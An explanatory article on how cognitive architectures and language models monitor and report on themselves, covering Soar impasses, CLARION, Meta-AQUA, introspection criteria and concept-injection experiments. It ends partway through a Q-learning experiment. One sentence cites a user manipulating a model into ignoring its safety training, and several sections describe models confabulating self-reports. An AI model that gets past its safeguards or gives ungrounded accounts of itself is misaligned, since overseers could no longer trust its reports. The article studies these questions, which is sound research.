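# How Cognitive Architectures Inspect and Evaluate Themselves, and How Reliable the Results Are

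## What introspection and self-evaluation are, and what makes them reliable

In AI research, introspection means forming a representation or report of one's own internal state that depends causally on that state. Self-evaluation means judging the quality or likely success of one's own output or ability. Both are forms of metacognition, a system's monitoring and control of its own cognition. The child psychologist John Flavell coined the term in the 1970s, as Proust (2025) recounts in *Metacognition*. AI researchers applied it to programs that keep records of their own reasoning, and more recently to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

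These definitions don't require consciousness. A program that searches its memory for a word, fails, and prints "retrieval failed" has reported one of its own states, and anyone who can read the code can check that the message depends on the failure. Language models are a harder case. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that these models learn from text full of people describing their inner lives. We should therefore expect a model to talk fluently about inner states whether or not its descriptions are based on anything happening inside it. Researchers call a plausible self-description with no such basis a confabulation.

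### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is the fixed part of an intelligent system. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) defines it as the memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces that do not depend on the task. The rest of the system is knowledge, which changes when the system learns a new task such as chess or cookery.

Many architectures, including Soar, grew out of the production system, a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) repeats Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 example of a thermostat, which turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Rules alone do not determine what happens when several apply at once, so an architecture adds memory, senses and a procedure for choosing which rule to apply.

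Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, describe the parts that these systems tend to share. Perception delivers information to working memory, which holds the system's current picture of its situation and goals. Of the two long-term memories, procedural memory stores skills and declarative memory stores facts and experiences. In each cycle, the system tests procedural memory against the contents of working memory and selects one action, which changes working memory, perhaps by calling up a fact or starting a movement. According to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), a cycle in humans would last about 50 milliseconds, and planning would consist of many cycles in a row, with no separate planning module. When the system's knowledge does not settle what to do next, Soar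 treats this impasse as a problem and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

Introspection depends on what the architecture records in working memory, because its rules can test only what is there. For example, the rules that reason about the task can also reason about a retrieval that has just failed, but only if the architecture records the failure in working memory.

### Language models and the agents built on them

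A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). The software around the model draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and at each layer every token in the text has its own list of numbers, called its activations. Each layer updates those numbers, partly through self-attention, which *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as an operation in which one token's representation draws on those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

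A model gets most of its knowledge from initial training on text. Post-training then shapes how it answers questions, including questions about itself. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Versions with the same initial training, but post-trained to avoid refusals, did better, so the reluctant models' weak results were due at least partly to how they had been trained to answer.

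A large language model is a cognitive architecture only in a loose sense. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the context window, the text a model can take in at once, to working memory, and treats the model's weights, the numbers set by training, as a form of long-term memory. Sumers and colleagues compare a model to a production system whose rules all have the form X → XY, "given text X, continue with Y", with a probability for each continuation. But nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a person can read Soar's rules, and nobody built in a place for the model to record notes about its own processing.

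A language model has two sources of information about its earlier computation. It receives the text it has already written as input, and it can access the activations at earlier tokens through self-attention. An outsider can read the text just as well as the model can, so only the activations are private in any interesting sense. Much of the dispute about introspection in language models concerns whether a given self-report drew on those activations.

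The comparison fits better for an agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Sumers and colleagues describe agents by their memories, their internal and external actions, and the loop in which they plan and execute. Such an agent can keep a trace, a stored record of its steps, which the model can review in a later call.

### Object level and meta level

The standard picture of self-monitoring comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level and updates that model. Control acts in the other direction, starting, continuing, changing or stopping what the object level is doing. Control brings back no information by itself, so the meta level needs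 monitoring to keep its model current. The object level has no model of the meta level, which distinguishes this relation from an ordinary exchange of information, such as two department chairmen comparing notes on their departments.

When a student prepares for an exam, reading and memorising belong to the object level. At the meta level, the student judges which items are hard and which are already learned, then decides what to study for the rest of the evening. Such judgements can guide behaviour even when they are badly wrong. In one of Nelson's experiments, college students were told to study each item until they felt sure they would recall it, but they recalled only 49 per cent on the test.

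Because of errors like this, Nelson and Narens treat introspective reports as data to explain. They compare their approach to that of an optics researcher who studies what a telescope gets right and where it distorts, unlike an early astronomer who took the view through it as a faithful picture of the sky. Early psychologists had taken introspection at face value, as the astronomer did the telescope. According to the entry on introspection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, those who relied on it alone reached a standoff over whether thoughts without any sensory imagery exist, with each side citing its own inner observations.

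*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the two-level scheme to language models. It gives models 524 items and, after each answer, asks them whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. A model that withdraws a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones shows some link between monitoring and control. The models' ranking by accuracy was largely the reverse of their ranking by sensitivity to error.

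Much of the work called metacognition is more loosely connected to Nelson and Narens. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that the term has no agreed definition for language models and that many papers use it for any reflection on an answer followed by revision. A model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake may be doing exactly what it would do with someone else's draft, which is useful but doesn't require access to the model's own state.

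### State reports, evaluations and explanations

A system can report about itself "I could not retrieve that word", "I am 80 per cent sure of this answer" or "I picked this washing machine because it is quiet", and each of these statements has to be checked in a quite different way.

The remark about retrieval is a report of a state. To check it, an investigator needs independent access to that state, through a log or a measurement of activations, and preferably a way to alter the state and see whether the report changes too.

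The 80 per cent figure is an evaluation of performance, so we can check it without examining the system's internal workings. We collect many answers and test whether confidence matches the rate of being right (calibration) and separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). A confidence estimate based entirely on how hard the question looks could pass both tests and be useful without any introspection.

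The washing machine remark explains a decision, and it is true only if quietness affected the choice. Its plausibility is weak evidence, since people too give sincere but mistaken accounts of why they acted. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) built a setting where such explanations can be checked. They trained a language model to choose between products on behalf of invented characters, each with randomly drawn weights for five attributes such as noise and price. During training, the model saw choices but never the weights. The researchers then used the model's choices to infer the weights it was actually using, and separately asked it to state them.

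Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it was using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training in self-report. The setting is narrow, but it shows that a model can be much better at making a decision than at describing how it makes it.

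### Lindsey's four criteria

For a self-description to count as introspective awareness, Lindsey requires it to meet four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

Accuracy is the obvious requirement for reliable introspection. Models fail to meet it both by claiming knowledge they lack and by denying knowledge they have. They can also misdescribe how they carry out a calculation.

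A description is grounded if it depends causally on the thing it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A true description can still be ungrounded. For example, a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is correct, but it produces that sentence because of its training, without inspecting its own structure. A different kind of network with the same training would presumably produce the same sentence, which would then be false. Lindsey tests for grounding with concept injection, which involves adding a vector that represents a known concept to the model's activations and then asking the model about its internal state.

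Internality requires the influence to run inside the model, not through text it has already produced. Suppose a user manipulates a model into ignoring its safety training, and the model then says that something is wrong with it. If it says this because it reread its own strange answers, an attentive outside reader could have noticed the same thing.

Metacognitive representation is harder to identify. Suppose that experimenters stimulate activations that push a model towards the word "love", and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", following the wording of the question, and the push then makes "love" the next word. The sentence is accurate, depends on the state, and did not come from reading earlier output. Yet the model did not need to represent anything about itself at any point before the last word. Lindsey wants the report to come from an internal representation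 of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", rather than from a direct translation of the push into a word.

Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for such representations is indirect. When the model is asked whether it detects an unexpected thought, injecting the concept "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes"; some further step has to turn the disturbance into a judgement that there is one. Comparison with trials without an injection is essential, because a model that always answers "yes" would otherwise seem to detect the injected concepts.

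Atkinson and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only accuracy (which they call faithfulness) and grounding. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) instead defines introspection as reasoning inside the network about the model's own policy, meaning its dispositions to respond in particular ways. A model could meet that definition by predicting its own behaviour well, without reporting any momentary state.

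### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions. One is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on information from internal states that the input alone could not supply. If a simple classifier that sees only the input words can produce the same self-report, the model's success is not evidence that it consulted its own state.

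Second-order computation means that the report must come from a representation *about* the model's task-related representations. Using internal states is not enough, because a language model does that in every task. It computes the label for a negative film review from its activations, for example, but that isn't considered introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the additional requirement to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves. Their most difficult example for experimenters is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation vector passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, through a direct causal path, without monitoring the model's representations as representations.

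The two lists overlap only partly. Lindsey's internality criterion rules out reports that the model infers from its own earlier output, while privileged access rules out reports that an outsider could infer from the input. A model's report that it registers a review as negative could be accurate, grounded and internal but still lack privileged access, because any reader of the review could have guessed the same. A report can also meet the privileged access criterion when its grounding is in doubt. For example, training a model to make certain choices might also store a fact in it about its preferences. An outsider who sees only the question could not supply that fact, but the model's report of it need not depend on the process that makes the choices. Concept injection rules out inference from the input because it changes the model's activations but not the text it reads.

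Metacognitive representation and second-order computation are nearly the same requirement, but researchers disagree about what meets it. Lindsey allows the internal recognition to capture only that a thought was unusual in its context. Singh and colleagues reply that a general sensitivity to irregularities would explain the same reports. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rejects this contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. It interprets Lindsey's criteria as counting the detection of an internal anomaly as introspective access, provided that the report meets the grounding and internality criteria and that the change does not directly produce the answer, as the push towards "love" does. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about animals and infants. Proust describes one camp that uses the word metacognition only when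 a creature represents its own uncertainty in an explicit judgement, and another that also accepts a feeling of uncertainty.

A threshold rule and a true monitor can give identical answers, so researchers cannot tell them apart by accuracy scores. Singh and colleagues suggest examining how the internal signal behaves. If it stands for "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and later computation should use it, for instance to hedge an answer. It should also respond to tampering even without its usual trigger, a large activation, and should not respond to an unusually large activation when there has been no tampering. Researchers can run such checks far more easily on a language model than on a person, because they can record and alter the model's activations directly.

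## Where self-monitoring sits in an architecture

The object level does the task, and the meta level monitors that work. A designer can assign these jobs to two separate modules, or have a single module work on the task and then assess its own progress. The choice affects what information the monitor has and what happens when the monitor goes wrong.

*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan et al., 2025) reviews 37 architectures that keep records of their own reasoning and use them to improve their performance. It identifies four arrangements of levels. Few designers had described their systems in these terms, so one of the reviewers sorted the systems by hand. The share of systems in each arrangement shows what designers have preferred, not what works best.

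### Four arrangements of levels

Just over half of the architectures (54.1 per cent) have a separate meta level above the object level, as in Nelson and Narens's scheme. MIDCA, for example, runs one cycle for the task and another for its own reasoning. Both cycles have the same six phases: perceive, interpret, evaluate, intend, plan and act. GPME is an add-on meta level for architectures that lack one.

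Nearly a fifth of the architectures have a single level, where the same mechanisms reason about both the task and the system's own states. These systems can still keep the two kinds of information separate. BICA, for example, holds its current thoughts in a mental state labelled "I-Now" and its thoughts about those thoughts in another labelled "I-Meta". When BICA reflects, "I-Meta" briefly takes the role of "I-Now", and the same component processes it.

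Architectures with many stacked levels are rarer. The SALS architecture has five layers, each of which monitors and controls the one below. The lowest layer reacts to events with built-in responses, and the second reacts with learned ones. The next three, in ascending order, are deliberative, reflective and "super-reflective".

In the remaining arrangement, which Nolte and colleagues call federated, several monitors work side by side and watch each other as well as the object level. Kennedy and Sloman designed such a system in 2002 to protect itself against tampering. It logs every rule that fires and learns what normal operation looks like. A monitor then raises an alarm when an expected event does not occur.

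### Who monitors the monitor?

Designers of unified systems often defend their choice with a regress argument. If monitoring a piece of cognition always takes a separate module, then the monitoring module needs its own monitor, because monitoring is itself cognition. That monitor needs another, and so on without end, which makes the system impossible to build.

There are practical reasons to want the third module. Monitoring takes time and computation, and something should check whether the improvement in performance is worth it. Nolte and colleagues also cite psychological evidence that people can evaluate their own metacognitive judgements, so humans seem to take at least one further step.

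The regress assumes that every monitor needs a monitor and that a monitor must be a separate module from whatever it monitors. Designs with one separate meta level drop the first assumption, which leaves nothing to catch the meta level's mistakes. Towers with finitely many layers drop it too, since nothing monitors their top layer, such as the super-reflective layer in SALS.

Unified designs give up the second assumption. A mechanism that can reason about any content it is given can also reason about its own earlier monitoring, and it can repeat this as often as necessary without new parts. BICA's designers go further and argue that a system with separate modules doesn't have true metacognition, because its cognition never examines itself. That seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "metacognition". For reliability, it matters more that a unified system uses the same machinery to do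 the work and to check it, so one fault can damage both.

Federated designs keep both assumptions but arrange the monitors in a circle instead of a chain, so every monitor has another watching it and none is at the top. If an attacker disables one, the others may detect its abnormal behaviour and repair it. This works best when most of the monitors are sound. If there are only two and each reports that the other is faulty, their reports alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

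### Impasses and substates in Soar

Soar, in development since the early 1980s, is a unified system that can add levels of reflection as it needs them. It works by choosing operators, which are actions such as moving a block or retrieving a fact. Some rules propose operators and others evaluate them, producing preferences such as "A is better than B" or "reject C". A fixed decision procedure then combines the preferences and selects one operator, and further rules carry it out.

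Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, lists three ways in which this process can get stuck:

- No rule proposes an operator.
- Rules propose several operators, but the preferences conflict or don't settle which is best.
- The same operator stays selected cycle after cycle, usually because the system lacks the knowledge to carry it out.

Each of these is an impasse. The Soar manual illustrates the decision process with a program that has to stack three blocks in a given order. The program marks the six possible first moves as equally acceptable, so Soar can pick one at random. Without that marking, they would produce a tie.

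Soar responds to a tie by creating a substate, a new structure in working memory with a link to the original state. According to the Soar tutorial, the substate contains the type of impasse ("tie"), a note that there are multiple choices, and an entry for each tied operator. Soar's rules can test these entries just as they test facts about blocks. One rule might propose trying each move on an internal copy of the table, and another might rate the results. The reasoning in the substate then adds a preference to the original state, such as "moving B onto C is best". The decision procedure can now select an operator, and Soar deletes the substate.

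If reasoning in the substate also reaches an impasse, Soar creates another substate below it, and so on. Soar handles the regress by adding only as many levels as the problem requires, all running on the same decision cycle, and removing them when they are no longer needed. In Laird's example, an agent is deliberating about which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. Only one proposal remains, so the impasse ends and Soar removes the substate.

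A substate is about as reliable as a report of an internal state can be, because the architecture creates it when the decision procedure fails to settle on a next step. But an accurate report can still be easy to misread. When an operator stays selected for many cycles, the agent may not know how to carry it out, or a robot arm may still be moving. The absence of an impasse is even weaker evidence. If a badly written rule strongly prefers the wrong move, the decision procedure selects that move without an impasse, and no reflection takes place.

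Learning makes impasses less frequent. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it to find the facts in the original state that they depended on. In a process called chunking, it then builds a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. The next time the same situation arises, the new rule fires at once and there is no impasse. An experienced Soar agent therefore reflects less than a novice on the same task.

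### A unified proposal for the Common Model

Laird and colleagues want to extend this approach to the Common Model of Cognition, the shared design behind Soar and several related architectures. They propose that metacognition should use the same cycle, modules and often knowledge as other reasoning, and differ only in its subject. To make this possible, they add three sources of information to working memory.

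The most immediate source is a set of process-state buffers, one for each module. Each buffer is a reserved area of working memory where the module posts information about its own operation. A memory module could report whether a retrieval succeeded, its confidence in the result, or a partial answer ("it starts with an A"). It could also report a feeling of knowing, a signal that memory holds the answer even though the retrieval has not produced it. Perception could report surprise, or that it cannot recognise part of a scene.

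These buffers describe only the present, so the proposal also includes episodic memory, a record of what working memory contained over time. The agent can retrieve a sequence of past situations and reason about the choices it made in them.

The agent also needs a way to represent hypothetical situations, past or future. These representations must resemble real situations closely enough for the agent to apply its ordinary knowledge to them and work out what it would do. But they must also be marked as hypothetical, or the agent might act on something it had only imagined.

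In one example, a one-armed robot uses both episodic memory and hypothetical situations. The robot has put several leftovers into a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each one, and its instructor tells it to do better. It retrieves the episode and finds that it kept returning to exactly the same situation, because it closed the door and then immediately opened it again. It then imagines having just stored one item with others still waiting, suppresses closing the door, and learns to do the same in future. The robot did not detect the inefficiency by itself, and the signal to reflect came from the instructor.

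In another example, the agent plays Wordle, a puzzle in which the player guesses a five-letter word. Laird and colleagues divide the episode into initiation, reasoning and termination.

**Initiation.** The agent knows some of the letters and searches its semantic memory, which stores general facts, for a word that fits. The search returns "tripe", and the process-state buffer indicates that this is an uncommon word. So far the agent has been reasoning about the puzzle, but it now has information about its own memory that it can respond to.

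**Reasoning.** The agent searches its episodic memory for a time when "tripe" was a Wordle answer. It finds no specific episode, possibly because hundreds of similar games interfere with one another. But the buffer indicates that the word is very familiar. Since the word is generally rare, the agent infers that it was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle.

**Termination.** The agent discards "tripe" on the assumption that old answers don't come up again. With nothing left to settle about its own processing, it goes back to looking for a word.

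Both reports from memory could be accurate here and the conclusion could still be false. An agent that had recently read a recipe for tripe would also find the word uncommon but familiar, and it would discard a good guess. Process-state buffers would give an agent better evidence about itself, but it would still need the right knowledge to interpret that evidence. The proposal describes these episodes but doesn't measure a system's performance on them, so how well such an agent would do in practice is an open question.

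### What ACT-R, Sigma and Soar already have

Parts of the proposal already exist. Laird and colleagues compare Soar with ACT-R, which researchers use mainly to model human behaviour, and with Sigma, which shares much of the same structure.

| | ACT-R | Sigma | Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers that report the state of modules such as memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report when procedural memory cannot select an action | No | Yes, as a substate | Yes, as a substate |
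| Report on how desirable the current situation is | No | Something similar | No |
| Hypothetical situations | By the programmer's convention | In substates | In substates |
| Separate episodic memory | No, only some of its functions | No, only some of its functions | Yes |

The most important gap is in ACT-R's procedural memory. An ACT-R agent can detect that it failed to retrieve a fact, because the memory buffer has a status field with values such as "busy", "success" and "failure". But as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* explains, no buffer holds information about rule selection. ACT-R picks the matching rule with the best combination of fit and utility, a number that reflects past reward. If two rules were almost tied, working memory would hold no record of it, so no other rule could respond. An ACT-R programmer can still write rules that plan or reflect, but has to build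 by hand what Soar's substates supply automatically. The paper suggests that an extra buffer for impasses might give ACT-R at least one level of metareasoning.

Agents built on language models have a similar gap. The software around the model draws a next token even when the probabilities are spread over many continuations, so an agent doesn't halt when it has no good way to proceed. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that these agents lack a metacognitive layer and need a monitor to track a run's progress and a controller to intervene when the monitor signals a problem. It cites Soar's impasses as a precedent. They are a good precedent for interrupting an agent when its knowledge runs out, but a poor one for putting the monitor in a separate layer, because Soar detects impasses without one.

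### CLARION's metacognitive subsystem

Unlike Soar, CLARION has a separate subsystem for self-monitoring. It monitors and adjusts the other three, which handle action choice, general knowledge and motivation. All four combine explicit rules with neural networks, whose knowledge is harder to put into words. Wilson, Helie and Sun write in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems* that the networks carry out most metacognition, because people usually regulate their own thinking quickly and without effort.

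The metacognitive subsystem receives its information through a monitoring buffer, which contains statistics on how well the action and knowledge subsystems are performing and learning. Sun, Zhang and Mathews (2005), in *Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture*, describe one of these statistics in detail. When the knowledge subsystem considers several conclusions, each has a strength S. The buffer also records the relative strength of each conclusion i, which is its share of the total:

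RSᵢ = Sᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼ

A conclusion with a strength of 0.8 and a single rival at 0.2 has a relative strength of 0.8. With three rivals at 0.8 each, its relative strength falls to 0.25, although its own strength hasn't changed. Relative strength therefore measures how clearly one conclusion stands out from the others.

The subsystem can use this information to set goals for the action subsystem and decide what counts as a reward. It can also filter out irrelevant inputs, choose a method of reasoning or learning, and shift the balance between rules and networks. At the most detailed level, it sets numerical parameters, such as learning rates and the amount of randomness in choosing actions.

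Sun and colleagues used relative strength to explain a surprising result from an experiment that the psychologist Janet Metcalfe published in 1986. She gave 134 students a story with a puzzle in it. Every ten seconds, they rated how close they felt to the solution, from 0 ("cold") to 10 (certain). In the last ratings before they wrote down an answer, the students who got it right gave lower ratings than those who got it wrong.

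Metcalfe proposed that the successful students had thought of several plausible solutions and were still weighing them, while the others had thought of only one and felt sure of it. To simulate this, Sun and colleagues gave some simulated students many rules linking events in the story to possible answers, and others only a few. They treated relative strength as warmth. In the final rating, the simulated students averaged 3.3 when right and 5.2 when wrong, which matches the direction of the human result.

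The simulation had Metcalfe's explanation built into it, so it shows that the explanation could produce the pattern, not that it did so in the students. It also illustrates one way self-monitoring can fail. The monitoring buffer reported the relative strengths correctly, but they were a bad guide to whether the answer was right, because a conclusion can stand out for lack of competition.

### The price of a unified design

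CLARION can also draw conclusions from gaps in its own knowledge. In an older psychological study, one person who was asked whether Henry Kissinger is six foot six answered that he must not be, since they would have heard about it if he were. Wilson and colleagues describe how CLARION reproduces this kind of reasoning with questions about whether a river is long. CLARION starts with ordinary inference. If the monitoring buffer shows that every conclusion is weak, the metacognitive subsystem changes the goal to "lack-of-knowledge inference". A rule then checks how many associations in memory lead to the conclusion "long river". If there are many, the system evidently has a lot of information about long rivers, so its failure to identify this river as long suggests that it isn't, and the system answers no. If there are none, it gives no verdict.

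The unified proposal rules out that check, which depends on the contents of long-term memory. Laird and colleagues allow reasoning to use only what reaches working memory, and no module may inspect the long-term stores directly. They accept that this gives up "omniscient metareasoning", but it keeps memory efficient and the design consistent with neural models of memory. Copying everything into working memory to get around the restriction would be impractical, because Laird reports that matching rules takes significantly more computation as working memory grows.

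A unified agent thus has to discover its own skills largely by using them. It can't list its rules for playing chess, but it can imagine a position and see which move it selects. It learns about that position this way, but not much about the rest of its play. Laird finds roughly this much self-knowledge in Soar agents. He rates Soar's metacognition as "partial" because impasses concern the choice of actions and most agents lack the additional knowledge needed to reason about what they know. He rates Soar "no" on having a sense of self.

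Rules also cannot directly test some information about memory. ACT-R and Soar keep an activation value for items in memory, which reflects how recently and how often the system has used them. The agent in the Wordle example would need this sort of information to tell that a word is familiar, but in both architectures only the built-in memory processes can use these values. An agent can estimate them indirectly, for instance by timing how long a retrieval takes. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* suggests posting the activation of a retrieved item in the memory buffer as an indication of confidence, although the agent would then have to learn what the number means. The paper expresses more caution about letting rules change the values, which could interfere with the processes that compute them.

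Soar's episodic memory has a similar gap. It stores snapshots of the top state, where the agent interacts with the world, but not of the substates in which it deliberates. An agent looking back on a bad decision can retrieve the situation and what it did, but has to reconstruct how it decided.

Reflection also takes time away from the task. A separate meta level can run in parallel with the object level, whereas a Soar agent works through a substate one decision at a time. The agent can track the time and accept an imperfect or even random choice if time runs short.

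## Recording reasoning and diagnosing its failures

An agent that stores a trace of its reasoning can search it after a mistake for the step that went wrong. A trace is also useful when the reasoning was sound but the facts have changed. Nolte and colleagues imagine a household robot that plans to wash the laundry and hang it up to dry, and then learns that the forecast has changed to rain. If the robot recorded which decisions depended on the forecast, it can revise those and keep the rest of its schedule.

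Architectures differ in what they record. Kennedy and Sloman's self-protecting system logs the rules that fire and each check of whether a rule applies. MIDCA logs the input and output of each phase of its cycle. FORR, which chooses actions by combining many rules of thumb, also logs how much each one contributed to the choice.

### The five phases of a metacognitive cycle

Most of the architectures Nolte and colleagues reviewed process these records with methods similar to those they use on the task itself. The review divides the typical cycle into five phases (modelling, diagnosing, pinpointing, strategizing and repairing), though some systems merge or skip a few.

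Suppose the robot misses the new forecast, hangs the laundry outside, and rain soaks it. In the modelling phase, the meta level turns the robot's raw log into a description of its reasoning, such as "read the forecast at eight, chose the washing line at noon". Diagnosing means finding that something went wrong, here that the robot expected dry laundry and got wet laundry. Pinpointing means looking for the cause, which might be that the robot relied on a forecast four hours old. In the strategizing phase, the meta level considers remedies, such as checking the forecast before every outdoor job, and picks one. Repairing means working out the details of that remedy and directing the object level to carry it out.

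The architectures differ most in how they diagnose failures. Some compare the trace with a library of failure patterns that their designers wrote. Others store expectations about how the system normally behaves and investigate when something violates them.

### Meta-AQUA: matching a trace to a known failure

Meta-AQUA reads simple stories and tries to explain the characters' actions. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, tested it on stories from the generator Tale-Spin, which they had modified to include drug busts. In these stories, a character named Elvis lodges with a family and sometimes smokes marijuana, which the generator hides in a cupboard, in the refrigerator or under the carpet. A police officer comes looking for it, often with a drug-detection dog. Meta-AQUA started with experience of stories about terrorists and some general knowledge of physical causes.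 It had to learn about drug smuggling and ball games from its own failed explanations.

In one of the ball games, for example, Elvis is bored, so he and Lynn go outside to play, and Lynn hits the ball. Suppose Meta-AQUA's only stored reason for hitting something is to cause pain. It predicts that Lynn wants to hurt the ball. It then reads that she hit the ball to move it to Elvis.

Meta-AQUA now has an explanation that it expected and a different one that the story supplied. It classifies failures by comparing the two:

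| Type of failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The system expected one outcome and got another |
| Unexpected success | The system expected its reasoning to fail, but it worked |
| False expectation | The system expected an event that never came |
| Impasse | The system tried to find an explanation and couldn't, and the answer came later |
| Surprise | The system made no prediction, and the outcome showed that it should have |

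The contradiction over Lynn's reason for hitting the ball is only a symptom, and many different faults could have caused it. Cox and Ram sort the possible causes by whether they lie in the system's knowledge, goals, reasoning processes or input. In each category, something may be missing or wrong. The system may also have had the right item in memory but failed to select it.

To find the cause of a reasoning failure, Meta-AQUA examines its trace, a graph of mental states and processes. The links show which states made a process possible and what state it produced. The trace also records the system's grounds for each decision. The library of failure patterns contains graphs of the same kind, each describing a way reasoning can fail and listing learning goals that might prevent a repeat.

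Meta-AQUA retrieves patterns based on both the type of failure and the last stage of the reasoning. It fits the first pattern to the trace and checks whether the failure that the pattern describes occurred. It then checks the pattern's account of the cause. If something in the story or the trace contradicts that account, Meta-AQUA tries to explain the conflict, and if it can't, it moves on to the next pattern. If it lacks the information to decide, it stores the question and goes back to reading, in case the rest of the story contains the answer.

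In the ball game, the trace shows that Meta-AQUA had no alternative to the explanation about pain. The fault is therefore a gap in its knowledge, not a poor choice between explanations. Meta-AQUA needs one goal to acquire the new explanation and another to distinguish it from the old one, so that it retrieves each in the right circumstances.

The learning goals go to a planner, which selects learning algorithms from a toolbox and puts them in order. The order matters because the algorithms can interfere with one another. For example, one might delete every memory whose confidence is at or below some threshold, while another raises the confidence of certain memories. If the deletion runs first, it removes a memory at the threshold before the other algorithm can strengthen it.

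Cox and Ram found that Meta-AQUA performed significantly better with explicit learning goals than in a reflexive mode without them. Running the learning algorithms in an arbitrary order could make it perform worse than not learning at all. A system can diagnose a failure correctly and still make itself worse with the repair. The experiment is good evidence for planning the repair, but weaker evidence of how often the system identified the right cause. Cox and Ram had also not implemented the algorithm's final step, which was to evaluate what the system had learned.

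### Metacat: suppressing ideas that keep failing

Metacat solves letter puzzles, such as "if abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" The obvious approach, replacing the last letter with its successor, fails here because the alphabet has nothing after z. Metacat's predecessor, Copycat, had no memory of its attempts, so it could keep trying the same wrong solution indefinitely.

Metacat logs a failed idea as a "snag". When its trace shows that similar bad ideas keep coming back, it "clamps" the pattern, which makes the concepts behind those ideas less likely to come up again. After a while without important events, it removes the clamp, and the old ideas can combine with any it has generated in the meantime. If it has clamped many patterns without making progress, it stops working on the puzzle.

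This takes much less diagnosis than Meta-AQUA's method because Metacat only has to detect that it is repeating itself. A temporary clamp also does limited harm if the idea was good after all, whereas a permanent change carries more risk. PRODIGY, an older problem-solving system, can learn rules that permanently reject certain options, but it adds a rule only if its past traces suggest that the rule will save more search time than repeatedly checking it will take.

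### The Metacognitive Loop

A pattern library helps only with failures that somebody has foreseen. People often notice that a machine has gone wrong while the machine carries on. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, by Schmill, Oates and colleagues, attributes this to explicit expectations that people have and the machines lack.

*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes two failures. A robot in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a contest for autonomous vehicles, ran into a fence it couldn't see and kept trying to drive forward until people had to shut it down to save its motors. Mission control told a satellite to turn and look at a distant star, but forgot to include a command to turn back. The satellite's antenna then pointed away from Earth, so it could not receive a correction. The robot could have used an expectation that driving forward would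 change its position, and the satellite could have used an expectation of frequent contact with Earth.

In *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* (2005), Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis described a general remedy they called the Metacognitive Loop. The system notices that something is wrong, assesses the problem and its options, and guides its response. It doesn't need to find out exactly what is wrong. It might try things at random, ask for help, or move into a safe state and wait.

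Anderson and colleagues describe a version of the loop for a program that controls trains by conversation. A user types "Send the Boston train to New York", the program moves a train, and the user replies "No, send the Boston train to New York". An earlier program without the loop would send the same train again. The program with the loop detects the contradiction and infers that it may have picked the wrong train. It then sends a different train from Boston or, if there isn't one, asks for the train's name.

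A system using the loop mainly monitors itself, because the world is too large to monitor in full. Any change in the world that matters should affect the system's performance. But the system can miss opportunities this way. If a reward appears somewhere it has learned to avoid, its performance stays as expected, so nothing prompts it to look there.

### Testing the loop on a reinforcement learner

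Anderson and colleagues tested the loop on Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, which estimates the reward that will eventually follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and b ranges over the actions available there. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α (0.5 in the experiment) determines how far the value moves towards the new estimate. The discount γ (0.9) reduces the weight of future rewards.

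The learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. It usually took the action with the highest value, but 5 per cent of the time it moved at random. After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards. In the most extreme case, the corner worth 10 points and the corner worth −10 swapped values. The experimenters tested 22 such changes and ran each 20 times.

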